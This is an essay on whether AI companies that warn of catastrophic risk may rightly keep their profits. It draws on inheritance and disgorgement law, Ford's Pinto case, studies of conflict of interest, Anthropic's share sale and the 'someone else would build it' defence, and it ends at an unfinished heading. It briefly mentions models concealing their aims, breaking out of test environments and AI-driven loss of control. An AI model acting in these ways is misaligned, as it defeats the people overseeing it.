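In 1889, New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned in 1882, when he was 16. His grandfather had left him most of his estate and seemed to be having second thoughts. New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but Judge Earl, in *Riggs v. Palmer*, relied on an old maxim that "no one shall be permitted to profit by his own fraud" or by any other wrong or crime.

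Earl denied that this was an extra punishment, since the court took nothing Elmer already owned and only stopped him from acquiring property by murder. Judge Gray, who dissented, thought it was an extra punishment. Elmer had already been punished under the criminal law, and Gray thought the courts had no power to add to the penalty when the legislature had said nothing. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* adds that Elmer served only four years for the murder, and that most American courts rejected the ruling at first.

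The murder would have been just as wrong if there had been nothing to inherit. The court still had to decide who should get the farm, and it could take it from Elmer only because he had committed murder. A critic of AI companies can likewise agree that profit doesn't make their conduct wrong, but argue that they may not keep the profit because their conduct is wrong. He still needs a separate argument that their conduct is wrong, because the maxim doesn't establish that.

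Another difference is that Elmer stood to gain from the death itself, while an AI company makes its money by selling models and would lose everything in a catastrophe. A South African case comes closer. A safety-conscious man slept with a loaded revolver under his pillow, and one night it went off and killed his wife. He hadn't meant to hurt her, but the court wouldn't let him inherit under her will. So carelessness can be enough to forfeit a gain. But if the gun had never gone off and his wife had died of old age, he would have inherited everything, even though he had put her in the same danger every night.

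Disgorgement takes away a wrongdoer's gain, even if the victim lost no money. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the securities regulator can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors suffered a loss (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the remedy exists to strip wrongdoers of unjust gains rather than to compensate anyone. But there still has to be a wrong. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, left open whether the regulator can use the remedy when a violation doesn't invade investors' legally protected interests, because Sripetch hadn't denied that his did.

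The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with a case more like that of AI in *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc. v. Babstock* (2020). A man who had played electronic gambling machines wanted the operator to hand over six years of profits from them because, he said, it had failed to warn players of dangers that included addiction and suicidal thoughts. He argued that it should pay even if no player could show any harm. All nine judges agreed that his main legal theory, "waiver of tort", didn't exist in Canadian law. *SCC Waves Goodbye to Waiver of Tort*, by the law firm Blakes, reports the court's view that taking profits for negligence that had done no damage would create a remedy out of "legal nothingness". Four of the nine would still have let him sue for breach of contract, where a claimant doesn't always have to show a loss. But most people endangered by an AI company have no contract with it.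 Under the Canadian rule, a careless company that has so far harmed nobody would keep its profits.

A legislature could change this by making it illegal to expose people to the risk, as it does with speeding. If the law required companies to run certain tests before releasing a model, a court could take the proceeds of an illegal release without waiting for a disaster.

Whether the profit is morally tainted before any harm happens depends on whether people have a right not to be exposed to the danger, which is disputed. If they do, the company earns its money by violating that right, even in years when nothing goes wrong. If Thomson was correct to doubt that they do, the critic has to find some other wrong, such as recklessness or a broken promise about safety.

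### Paying someone to leave you alone

Robert Nozick objected to certain gains even before any harm has happened. In the part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* on productive exchange, he imagines a neighbour who plans an ugly building next to your land only so that you will pay him not to put it up. You may be better off paying than looking at the building, but you would have been better off still if he had never existed. You would be worse off without a baker, because you would have no bread. Nozick called the neighbour's kind of deal unproductive. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail Unproductive Exchanges Fraud and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, notes that Nozick considered this a sufficient reason to ban such deals, and that it may explain why people want to ban blackmail.

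Most of an AI company's sales pass Nozick's test, because a customer who wants help with a contract or a computer program gets something she would otherwise lack. Sales of protection against AI are harder to defend, because a hospital that buys an AI system to keep out hackers who use AI would need it less if the industry didn't exist. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found that investors regard talk of an AI apocalypse as, if anything, good for business, since companies and governments will have to buy AI to protect themselves from AI.

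An AI company that sells a hospital protection against hackers who use AI isn't blackmailing it, because the company doesn't threaten to attack the hospital, and the hackers may be using a rival's model. A locksmith does nothing wrong by selling locks in a town full of burglars, but if he also sold the burglars their tools, people would be right to object to his profits on the locks, even before the next burglary.

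The test also applies to any plan to pay companies for slowing down. The public would be buying safety that it would have had for free if the companies had never existed. Nozick allowed payment to people who give up something they really wanted to do. For example, an author who leaves a secret out of his book may ask for the royalties he loses, but no more. An AI company could argue that it is in the author's position, because it wants to build the model for ordinary business reasons and didn't invent the plan to sell its restraint.

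### A surgeon, a vaccine maker, an arms dealer and a bank

People make money around danger in different ways. One way to distinguish these ways is to ask what would happen to people's income if the danger disappeared at no cost.

A surgeon who charges for an operation that kills 2% of patients would earn at least as much if it killed none, and would probably get more patients, so she profits despite the risk. The patient, who bears that risk, has also agreed to the operation and stands to benefit from it.

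A vaccine maker profits by reducing a risk it didn't create. It earns its money by making people less likely to catch a disease, even if a few have bad reactions to the vaccine. In one sense it depends on the danger, because it would lose its income if the disease disappeared. But if the same company had also let the virus out of a laboratory, people wouldn't say it profits by reducing a risk.

An arms dealer earns more when the world becomes more dangerous. If he supplies a country that is under attack, he may reduce the danger to its people, much as the vaccine maker does. But he profits from a risk he helps create if he supplies both sides, because each sale to one side gives the other a reason to buy more.

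The bank is a less obvious case. Suppose its owners have put in $2bn, and it makes a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $1bn and a 10% chance of losing $20bn. On average the bet loses $1.1bn. If the public covers any loss beyond the owners' $2bn, the owners gain $0.7bn on average and the public loses $1.8bn. The owners can expect a profit only because the public would bear most of the loss, and they wouldn't make the bet without that cover.

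An AI company earns money in several of these ways at once. It would still earn its income from useful work if the danger vanished, and in that respect it resembles the surgeon, except that most of the people at risk never consented. When it sells protection against AI, it falls somewhere between the vaccine maker and the arms dealer, depending on how much it adds to the threat. When it releases a model early to save the $100bn that a year of safety work would have cost, it resembles the bank, because it makes that money by leaving other people with a risk it could have removed.

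The money a company makes by being less careful than it should be is profit from the risk, and it is a better target for critics than profit in general. Taking it away would leave the reward for useful work alone. A regulator would have to estimate what a careful company would have earned, which is difficult but easier than pricing extinction. In the standard economic model this is an externality, because the company keeps what it saves on precautions while other people bear the added risk. A charity could skip the same precautions for faster progress or fame, so even here the fault lies in skipping them, and profit is mainly a motive for doing so.

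### Judging your own case

In *Riggs*, Earl borrowed an example from the English jurist William Blackstone. If Parliament gives a man power to try every case that arises on his manor, he still can't try one in which he is a party, because it would be unreasonable "that any man should determine his own quarrel". Somebody with $20bn of shares who decides whether his company should stop building AI is in much the same position, and may judge badly even if he is honest.

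A laboratory experiment gives good evidence that this happens to honest people. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the same file on a road accident and had them negotiate a settlement for real money, one as the injured motorcyclist and the other as the driver. When the students knew their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The researchers assigned sides at random and everyone had the same evidence, so knowing their side must have changed how the students read the file.

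Evidence from working scientists is less controlled but closer to real life. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Of the 22 reviews whose authors had financial ties to the food industry, 18 reached conclusions favourable to the drinks, compared with one of the nine reviews whose authors had no such ties. (The original paper misprinted the latter figure as four of nine, which Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) corrected in *Correction*.) Reviews by authors with ties were 7.4 times as likely to be favourable, but with so few reviews the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 47. Competitors of the sweetener industry had paid for the other four reviews by authors with ties, all of which were unfavourable.

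Five of the reviews reached a favourable conclusion about the drinks despite unfavourable results. Authors with financial ties wrote all five. They evidently disclosed the bad results but drew a more favourable conclusion than those results supported.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, suggests that the usual effect is much smaller than sevenfold. It pooled comparisons from many studies of drugs and medical devices and found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others.

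Interests other than money also matter. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* found that six of eight conclusions were favourable to screening when the author declared a financial interest, compared with ten of 32 when the author declared none. But 12 of 19 conclusions by clinicians were also favourable, compared with 13 of 40 by people in public health and other non-clinical fields. Clinicians may earn money from screening, but they have also spent their careers treating patients. A charity staffed by AI researchers would have no shareholders, but its staff would still want their life's work to continue.

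These findings apply only partly to AI. Except in the experiment, nobody assigned the financial interests at random, and companies may hire people who already agree with them. The researchers studied questions about evidence, while the heads of AI companies decide what to do under great uncertainty.

People with large stakes in AI companies keep saying in public that the technology could kill everyone, which is also awkward for the theory. In February, Amodei said, "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" (Fortune, 2026). Not all the investors Peck spoke to would agree. But Hubinger and Marks had little to gain from telling the public how worried they were, and their candour is some evidence that owning shares doesn't stop people from seeing the danger.

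The sweetener reviews suggest looking for bias in the decision to continue rather than in the risk estimate. Someone can honestly report a 10% or 25% chance of disaster and still misjudge whether his own company should therefore stop, because his shares give him a financial incentive to continue. The companies may have good reasons to continue, and a conflict of interest doesn't refute them. But because of that conflict, outsiders should check the reasons for themselves and give little weight to the mere fact that the people who know most have decided to go on.

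The usual remedy is to give the decision to somebody else. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who won't be paid for the operation, and the surgeon can still charge for it. Anthropic seems to accept this principle. It tells investors that a trust with "financially disinterested" trustees can elect most of the company's directors. In September, Amodei (2026) also promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. Such evaluators can tell the public that a company is judging badly, but they can't make the company stop.

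### What the money pays for

The objection began by comparing a company with a charity that created the same danger, but a charity would struggle to raise enough money to create it. Anthropic had raised $141bn by its October filing and still had $131bn of it, according to Mowshowitz, and it had committed to roughly $800bn of computing power. Americans gave $617bn to all charities in 2025, according to figures quoted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Even if Anthropic spreads its payments over several years, no charity could expect to raise that much from donors, whereas investors supply it because they hope for a return.

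If the hope of profit brings in the money, and the money brings dangerous systems closer, then profit increases the risk. This answers the objection most directly, because it denies that the two laboratories are equally dangerous. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In a June statement, the company described the same process as a way of losing control. Amodei concedes part of the point in his September essay, writing that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and make the risks more acute.

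Amodei argues that the same commercial incentives can also be made to favour safety. Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety as well. Commercial success also pays for safety research on the most capable models, which is expensive. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to learn from. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

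A broader argument for profit is that customers pay for AI because it is useful to them, and investors can see from high profits where more of it is wanted. If AI will cure diseases, getting there sooner saves lives, so capital that speeds it up does good as well as harm. Nottingham also reports a law student's argument that a company needs a surplus to pay for insurance against the damage it may do. A company that made no profit would have less money to compensate its victims.

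All this is true of the ordinary risks of AI. Businesses don't want software that leaks their data, so they will pay more for a model that doesn't. It is much less clear that the market rewards a company for reducing the chance of extinction. When Peck asked an analyst at the ratings agency S&P whether investors cared about the AI apocalypse, he answered "No" and said the question didn't really come up in meetings. One investor was far more worried about a failure like the faulty update that wiped out much of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company. Investors with those priorities will push a company to prevent embarrassing accidents but let it decide for itself what to do about the risk of extinction.

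Profit that funds safety work also funds work on capability. If a company doubles its spending on both, it may understand its models better, but their capabilities may still grow faster than its understanding. So whether profit makes the world safer depends on how the company divides the money and on whether its rivals would have advanced as quickly without it.

### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy. Canelakes reports that the Associated Press valued the pledges at $112bn at the offer price. The filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. The terms of the offering also bar them from selling most of their shares for up to a year.

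If the founders do give the money away, the result will be fairer than if they had kept everything. But $112bn is $14 for each person on Earth, enough to pay for a risk of about one in 71,000. The people at risk would also have no claim to the money, because the founders choose who receives it.

The pledge is a weaker answer to someone who thinks the gain is wrongful. The court would hardly have let Elmer Palmer inherit the farm even if he had promised to give most of it to charity, because he would still have had the benefit of deciding where it went, which disgorgement takes away.

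Giving money away doesn't restore a founder's impartiality either. The fifth that he keeps is worth about $4bn on average, more than most people could easily spend. If he cares about the causes he plans to support, he also has an unselfish reason to want a higher share price. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund gives charities that hope for its grants a similar reason to want the company to grow. The fund, which is separate from the founders' pledges, holds 846.8 million shares, worth $74bn when Canelakes wrote. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline, reportedly the offer price.

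The founders could give up their money without giving up power. Through their own company, they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though the trust can still choose most of the board. As Sataua explains, a founder has a say in how those votes are cast as long as he keeps 2% of the shares he had at the time of the sale. He could therefore give away the other 98% and help run the company as before.

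The founders' gifts also wouldn't slow Anthropic down, because giving shares to a charity takes no money out of the company. Anthropic would have the same cash and the same contracts for computing power, and could train its next model just as soon.

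## Does it matter that the company believes in the danger?

Premise 1 of the argument is about what a company believes, so it applies only to companies that think their own work is dangerous. Critics argue that if the leaders of a company that warns of extinction mean what they say, they are knowingly risking other people's lives, and if they don't, they are misleading the public.

Whether or not a company believes in the danger, its position does not automatically justify a ban on profit. People who believe in a danger can have a good reason to go on, as a surgeon does when she performs a risky operation. If a company has invented the danger, the law can punish it for lying, but an imaginary risk is no reason to take away its profits. Some people fit neither case because they half believe in the danger, much as most of us half believe that we will die one day.

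### What the hunter knew

American criminal lawyers have worked out in some detail how much a person's state of mind should count. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many state legislatures have drawn on, distinguishes four ways of being at fault, any of which could apply to a hunter who fires into the woods and kills a walker.

- He acted purposely if he wanted to kill someone.
- He acted knowingly if he was practically certain that the shot would kill someone.
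- He acted recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of killing someone.
- He acted negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't.

Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. If a statute doesn't mention a state of mind, prosecutors under the Code must prove at least recklessness. So a hunter who thought about walkers and fired anyway can be guilty of a crime when a hunter who never thought about them is not.

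A chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% has admitted he is aware of a substantial risk. The remaining question is whether the risk is unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the definition, quotes the Code's drafters, who gave the example of a surgeon. She may perform an operation that will very likely kill the patient if she reasonably thinks he has no safer chance. The drafters admitted that they couldn't state the test in a way "that does not beg the question in the last analysis". A jury has to weigh the risk, the purpose and what the person knew, and decide whether to condemn him.

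A company that sincerely believes its work is dangerous isn't automatically reckless, just as a surgeon isn't reckless merely for knowing that an operation is dangerous. To show that Anthropic or OpenAI is reckless, a critic has to argue about the size of the risk, the benefits and the safer alternatives, and would have to do so even if the company had never mentioned extinction.

### Ford's crash tests

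In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), an appeal court upheld punitive damages against Ford. The company knew from its own crash tests that the car could seriously injure or kill people in a collision at 20 to 30 miles an hour. The judges also cited evidence that Ford could have corrected the design cheaply but delayed the fix after weighing lives and limbs against profits.

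Ford argued that punitive damages required malice, and that malice meant wanting to hurt somebody. The judges held that "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury was enough. The jury had awarded $125m, but Ford ended up owing $3.5m, as Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010) points out.

AI companies could repeat Ford's objection that a safer design is almost always possible, so if awareness of any possible harm amounted to malice, nearly every design decision would be malicious. The judges accepted that the harm had to be probable. That requirement suits cars better than it suits AI. The chance that any one Pinto would burn was small, but Ford sold so many that it could be nearly sure some would. An AI company that believes there is a 10% risk of catastrophe is exposing everyone to a single gamble that will probably turn out well.

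The judges also had to decide whose knowledge counted as Ford's. Two senior engineers knew about the fuel tank but said they were powerless to change it. The judges treated the knowledge as Ford's because vice presidents with the power to decide also knew. By that test, Amodei's estimate counts as Anthropic's, but a junior researcher's might not.

What Ford knew mattered only for the punitive damages, though. Ford owed its victims ordinary damages because the car was defective, regardless of what anyone at the company knew.

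### Candour and cigarettes

Cigarette companies dealt with the danger of their product very differently. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives decided to call for more research rather than fight the evidence against smoking directly. In 2006 a federal judge found that the main American cigarette companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

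The cigarette makers' deception added to the harm from their products, because smokers who knew the truth could have quit. People who hear Anthropic's warnings can't opt out of the risk as smokers could, but they can vote, and their governments can act. A cigarette maker that had admitted the danger in 1954 would have deserved more credit than its rivals, even though its cigarettes were just as deadly.

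Premise 1 gives the opposite result. Suppose two companies train the same kind of model with the same safeguards. The head of one says there is a 10% chance of disaster, and the head of the other says that is nonsense. The companies put the public in equal danger, but under Premise 1 only the candid one loses its profits.

Heads of AI companies disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3bn AI company and isn't worried, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical", as Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* reports. A rule that applied only to people who believe in the danger would stop Amodei but not LeCun or Zuckerberg.

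The sceptic may even be more dangerous than the believer, since he has less reason to take precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, mention Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. Others used his work before Congress to argue that the evidence didn't prove smoking caused lung cancer. Fisher smoked himself, so he may well have been sincere, but his sincerity didn't make smoking any less dangerous.

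A defender of premise 1 can say that we blame people more when they know about the danger they create. A man who knowingly drives with failing brakes behaves worse than one who doesn't know his brakes are failing. That is a fair judgement of the two drivers, but a policeman who wants to keep the road safe will take both cars off it.

### What candour would cost

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", a line Chakravorti picked out. Some of the statements likely to be used are in the same filing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its best models have capabilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. The company also concedes that users have got round its safeguards and may do so again. If someone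 got round them and built a weapon, the victims' lawyers would read those passages to the jury, just as Grimshaw's lawyers used the crash tests.

At present, a company that sells shares also takes a legal risk by keeping quiet, because investors can sue over what it leaves out. But if admitting the danger cost a company all its profits, keeping quiet would be much cheaper. Executives would stop writing essays about extinction and tell their staff to stop posting about it. Some employees would speak anyway. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2m in shares, a sum most people would find hard to turn down.

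Companies might also stop looking for danger if finding it meant forfeiting profit. Suppose a safety test costs $10m and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a fault that would cost $1bn to fix. The test's expected cost is $110m, which the company may well pay to avoid an accident. If knowing of the fault also meant forfeiting $10bn in profit, the expected cost would rise to $1.11bn, about ten times as much, but the test would protect the public no better than before.

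The *Model Penal Code* addresses part of this problem by treating a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes it is false. He can't claim ignorance because he chose not to confirm something almost certain. A company that cancels a test because it fears the result is already aware of a risk and so may be reckless, while a company that never considers what a test might find is at most negligent.

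If a shop mends a broken step after a customer falls on it, American courts generally don't let the customer use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because otherwise shops would have a reason to leave steps broken. A legislature could similarly stop lawyers from using a company's report of a dangerous test result as an admission of wrongdoing. The protection would have to cover only the report, not the company's conduct, because otherwise Ford could have escaped liability by sending its crash test results to a regulator while it kept selling the car.

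### A prospectus for everyone else

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to issue a second prospectus, a "Public Risk Statement", setting out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and he complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than their results.

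His model is a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. It includes a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor who lost some of his skill by relying on an algorithm. A Public Risk Statement would have to specify who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

That would help most with harms that have already happened. Extinction, the largest risk, has no past cases to record, so a company would have to publish test results and explain how it reached its estimates. Chakravorti also addresses his proposal to Anthropic, which already says more than its rivals. If Anthropic alone published such a statement, its opponents in court would have more to quote, and quieter companies would not face the same problem. The proposal would work better if every frontier developer had to answer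 the same questions, including those whose chief executives think extinction is a fantasy.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think the companies have motives other than safety. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI attract publicity and impress investors. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that people who call their product a threat to humanity are also calling their work supremely important. The danger is part of how Anthropic presents itself. In a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), the founders wrote that they started the company partly to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

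Kayser-Bril thinks the companies want to change the subject. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating a law on AI, and their concerns included discrimination and deepfakes. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them observed it. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning about extinction. He writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the law. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how governments regulate it.

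The events of 2023 also have a simpler explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, and both alarmed people who had no AI products to sell.

Alexander's rebuttal relies on such people. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Bengio, who had no post at a major AI company, began campaigning the same year.

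The heads of the companies were also worried before they founded them. Alexander links to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei, who didn't yet work in technology, debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

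Obsolete, writing in late 2024, adds that if talk of extinction were good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies would be expected to join in, but most of them dismissed the idea. Altman and Amodei had also begun to sound more optimistic as their companies grew, and Altman said in 2023 that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. Obsolete attributes this change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If that is right, speaking openly about the danger was already a disadvantage for the companies, and they responded by saying less. A cynic can reply that the alarm returned in September 2026, just before Anthropic's share sale, but Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set it off, had given up his Anthropic shares.

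This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere. But a belief that Amodei has held since 2013 can still be good advertising in 2026, so Alexander goes too far when he calls the cynical accounts "clearly false". Serazio (2026) makes the charge more carefully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks may be real, but says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Customers who hear that AI could end civilisation may well conclude that it can handle routine office tasks.

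A company can sincerely believe in the danger and still be self-interested about regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta fought a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, which is hard to explain if they talk about extinction in order to get regulated. But a company that honestly wants regulation may still prefer rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. Legislators can judge a proposed rule by its effects without settling whether its supporters are sincere. The British politician Darren Jones took this view in a September letter quoted by City AM. He noted that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw marketing hype, and wrote, "Either way, governments must now step in."

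### How investors reacted

Most of the investors and analysts who spoke to Peck took the warnings calmly. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence expected the danger to increase spending on AI and called the attention "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". Paul Kedrosky, an investor, knew of others who feared the talk would backfire, because the White House might respond by taking a stake in the company and diluting everyone else's.

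*Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026), published the day before Anthropic set its price, listed fears of an AI bubble, rising financing costs and Democrats' promises of a crackdown. The sale still went ahead. The company had first proposed $70 to $78 a share (Morrow and Gold, 2026, *Anthropic to seek $1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*), and the final price was $83, above the expected range (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*).

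Buyers could have believed the warnings and still paid the high price, because extinction would wipe out their other investments too. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of every company by a tenth, so it gives investors no reason to choose a bakery over Anthropic. They do have reason to care about lawsuits and new laws, which would hurt Anthropic but not the bakery.

An investor also can't judge a company's candour by the length of its warnings. According to a chart published by Mills, Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, run to 50,400.

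### Building what you fear

If AI developers sincerely fear catastrophe, it is strange that they keep building. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, attribute this partly to money and the belief that somebody else would build it, but more to people getting used to danger. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe. Other professions have also got used to needless danger. For more than two decades, anaesthetists accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's, perhaps because it looked good by the standards of medicine at the time.

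Founders also tend to be optimists, since pessimists seldom start companies. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some founders have never taken in what they themselves say about the danger. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". They argue that someone picturing his friends dead would sound horrified.

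This is a guess about other people's minds, as they admit. Tone is also poor evidence, since plenty of surgeons joke about death. But the guess would explain how a person can warn of extinction without lying and keep going to work.

Criminal law doesn't deal well with people who only half-believe in a danger. Ferzan (2001), in *Opaque Recklessness*, discusses people who know they are doing something risky but don't think through the particular harm they might cause. They fall outside the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness, and she says the law would need a wider definition or a new category to cover them. Under a rule that depended on belief, a jury might have to decide how clearly a chief executive had imagined the catastrophe.

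### What a rule should depend on

A legislature could instead ask what a careful developer ought to believe. A company would then gain nothing by refusing to run tests, because a careful developer would have run them, and LeCun would have to meet the same standard as Amodei. But juries often rely on experts to decide what is reasonable, and the experts disagree enormously. A company that saw no danger could call LeCun as a witness, while Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

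Permission to build should therefore depend on the risk itself, as far as outsiders can assess it. Outsiders can test whether a model helps people make weapons, conceals its aims or breaks out of a test environment, though they can't measure the chance of extinction. A regulator can require the same tests of every company before release. If companies also had to look for danger as a careful developer would, they couldn't profit from staying ignorant of it.

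A company's beliefs would matter in deciding how severely to punish it. Ford's managers deserved a heavier penalty because they knew the fuel tank was dangerous, and a company that hid a dangerous test result would deserve one too. A company that has warned for years that AI might kill everyone would struggle to persuade a court that it did not foresee a disaster.

Premise 1 should then be that, on the available evidence, the work carries a large chance of disaster, whether or not the company believes it does. The companies' warnings are part of that evidence, and they count against everyone who builds similar systems. If the danger is a reason to take away Anthropic's profits, it is an equally good reason to take away those of any company whose models are as dangerous, even if its chief executive is not worried.

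## Does it help that someone else would build it anyway?

The companies' main defence is that if one of them stopped building frontier AI, its rivals would carry on and nobody would be any safer. This defence depends on there being no law yet that treats every dangerous developer alike. Bengio complained in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race".

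### Founded because of each other

Sam Altman gave an early version of this defence in May 2015, in an email to Elon Musk that later became evidence in a lawsuit between them. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to work at the cutting edge because campaigning for safety wouldn't be enough. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar aims that came close to human-level AI first.

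Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessors. He and several colleagues then left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company might prefer the change brought by AI to take centuries, but that "we have to prepare for the outcomes we anticipate". The company also admitted that working on AI might have biased its view of what was coming.

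In September 2026, Amodei described the company's approach as a "middle way" between refusing to build AI, which he thinks would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it too fast, which he thinks is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". That is hard to reconcile with his own estimate of 10% to 25%, unless the estimate is a forecast that takes into account how the industry will behave.

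Google DeepMind made a milder version of this argument when it revised its safety framework in February 2025. It wrote that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what the others did.

All these people may be sincere, but each careful newcomer has become another competitor for the next one to worry about. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. As a result, three well-funded laboratories are racing one another where there might have been one or two. Other companies might have taken their place, though, and Meta and several Chinese developers did join the race.

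### Adding up marginal risk

This defence depends on a company's marginal risk, which is the difference the company makes to the total risk. Suppose other companies alone would create a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careful company joins them. Its safety work lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, but its competition makes the others hurry, which raises the risk by 2 points. The total is now 11%, so the company's marginal risk is 1 point, or 80 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

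In general, if safety work removes s points and extra speed adds a, the marginal risk is

a − s.

The company makes the world safer only if its safety work removes more risk than it adds by speeding up AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and the company invents safety methods that cut the risk from any developer using them by a fifth. If the developers responsible for half the risk adopt them, the total falls by 1 percentage point. But if the company also makes dangerous AI arrive four months sooner, and each lost month of preparation raises the risk by half a point, the earlier arrival adds 2 points, and the company has increased the risk overall.

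| What happens | Safety work removes | Speed adds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the danger comes from developers who adopt the methods | 1 | 2 | 11% |
| Every developer adopts them | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Every developer adopts them, and they work twice as well | 4 | 2 | 8% |
| Half adopt them, and AI arrives only one month sooner | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5% |

The example leaves out accidents with the company's own models, which would add to the total. It also leaves out any customers and researchers the company takes from a more reckless rival, which would reduce the total. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real company, but the industry's record gives some idea of how much rivals copy one another's safety work and speed one another up.

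### What rivals copied

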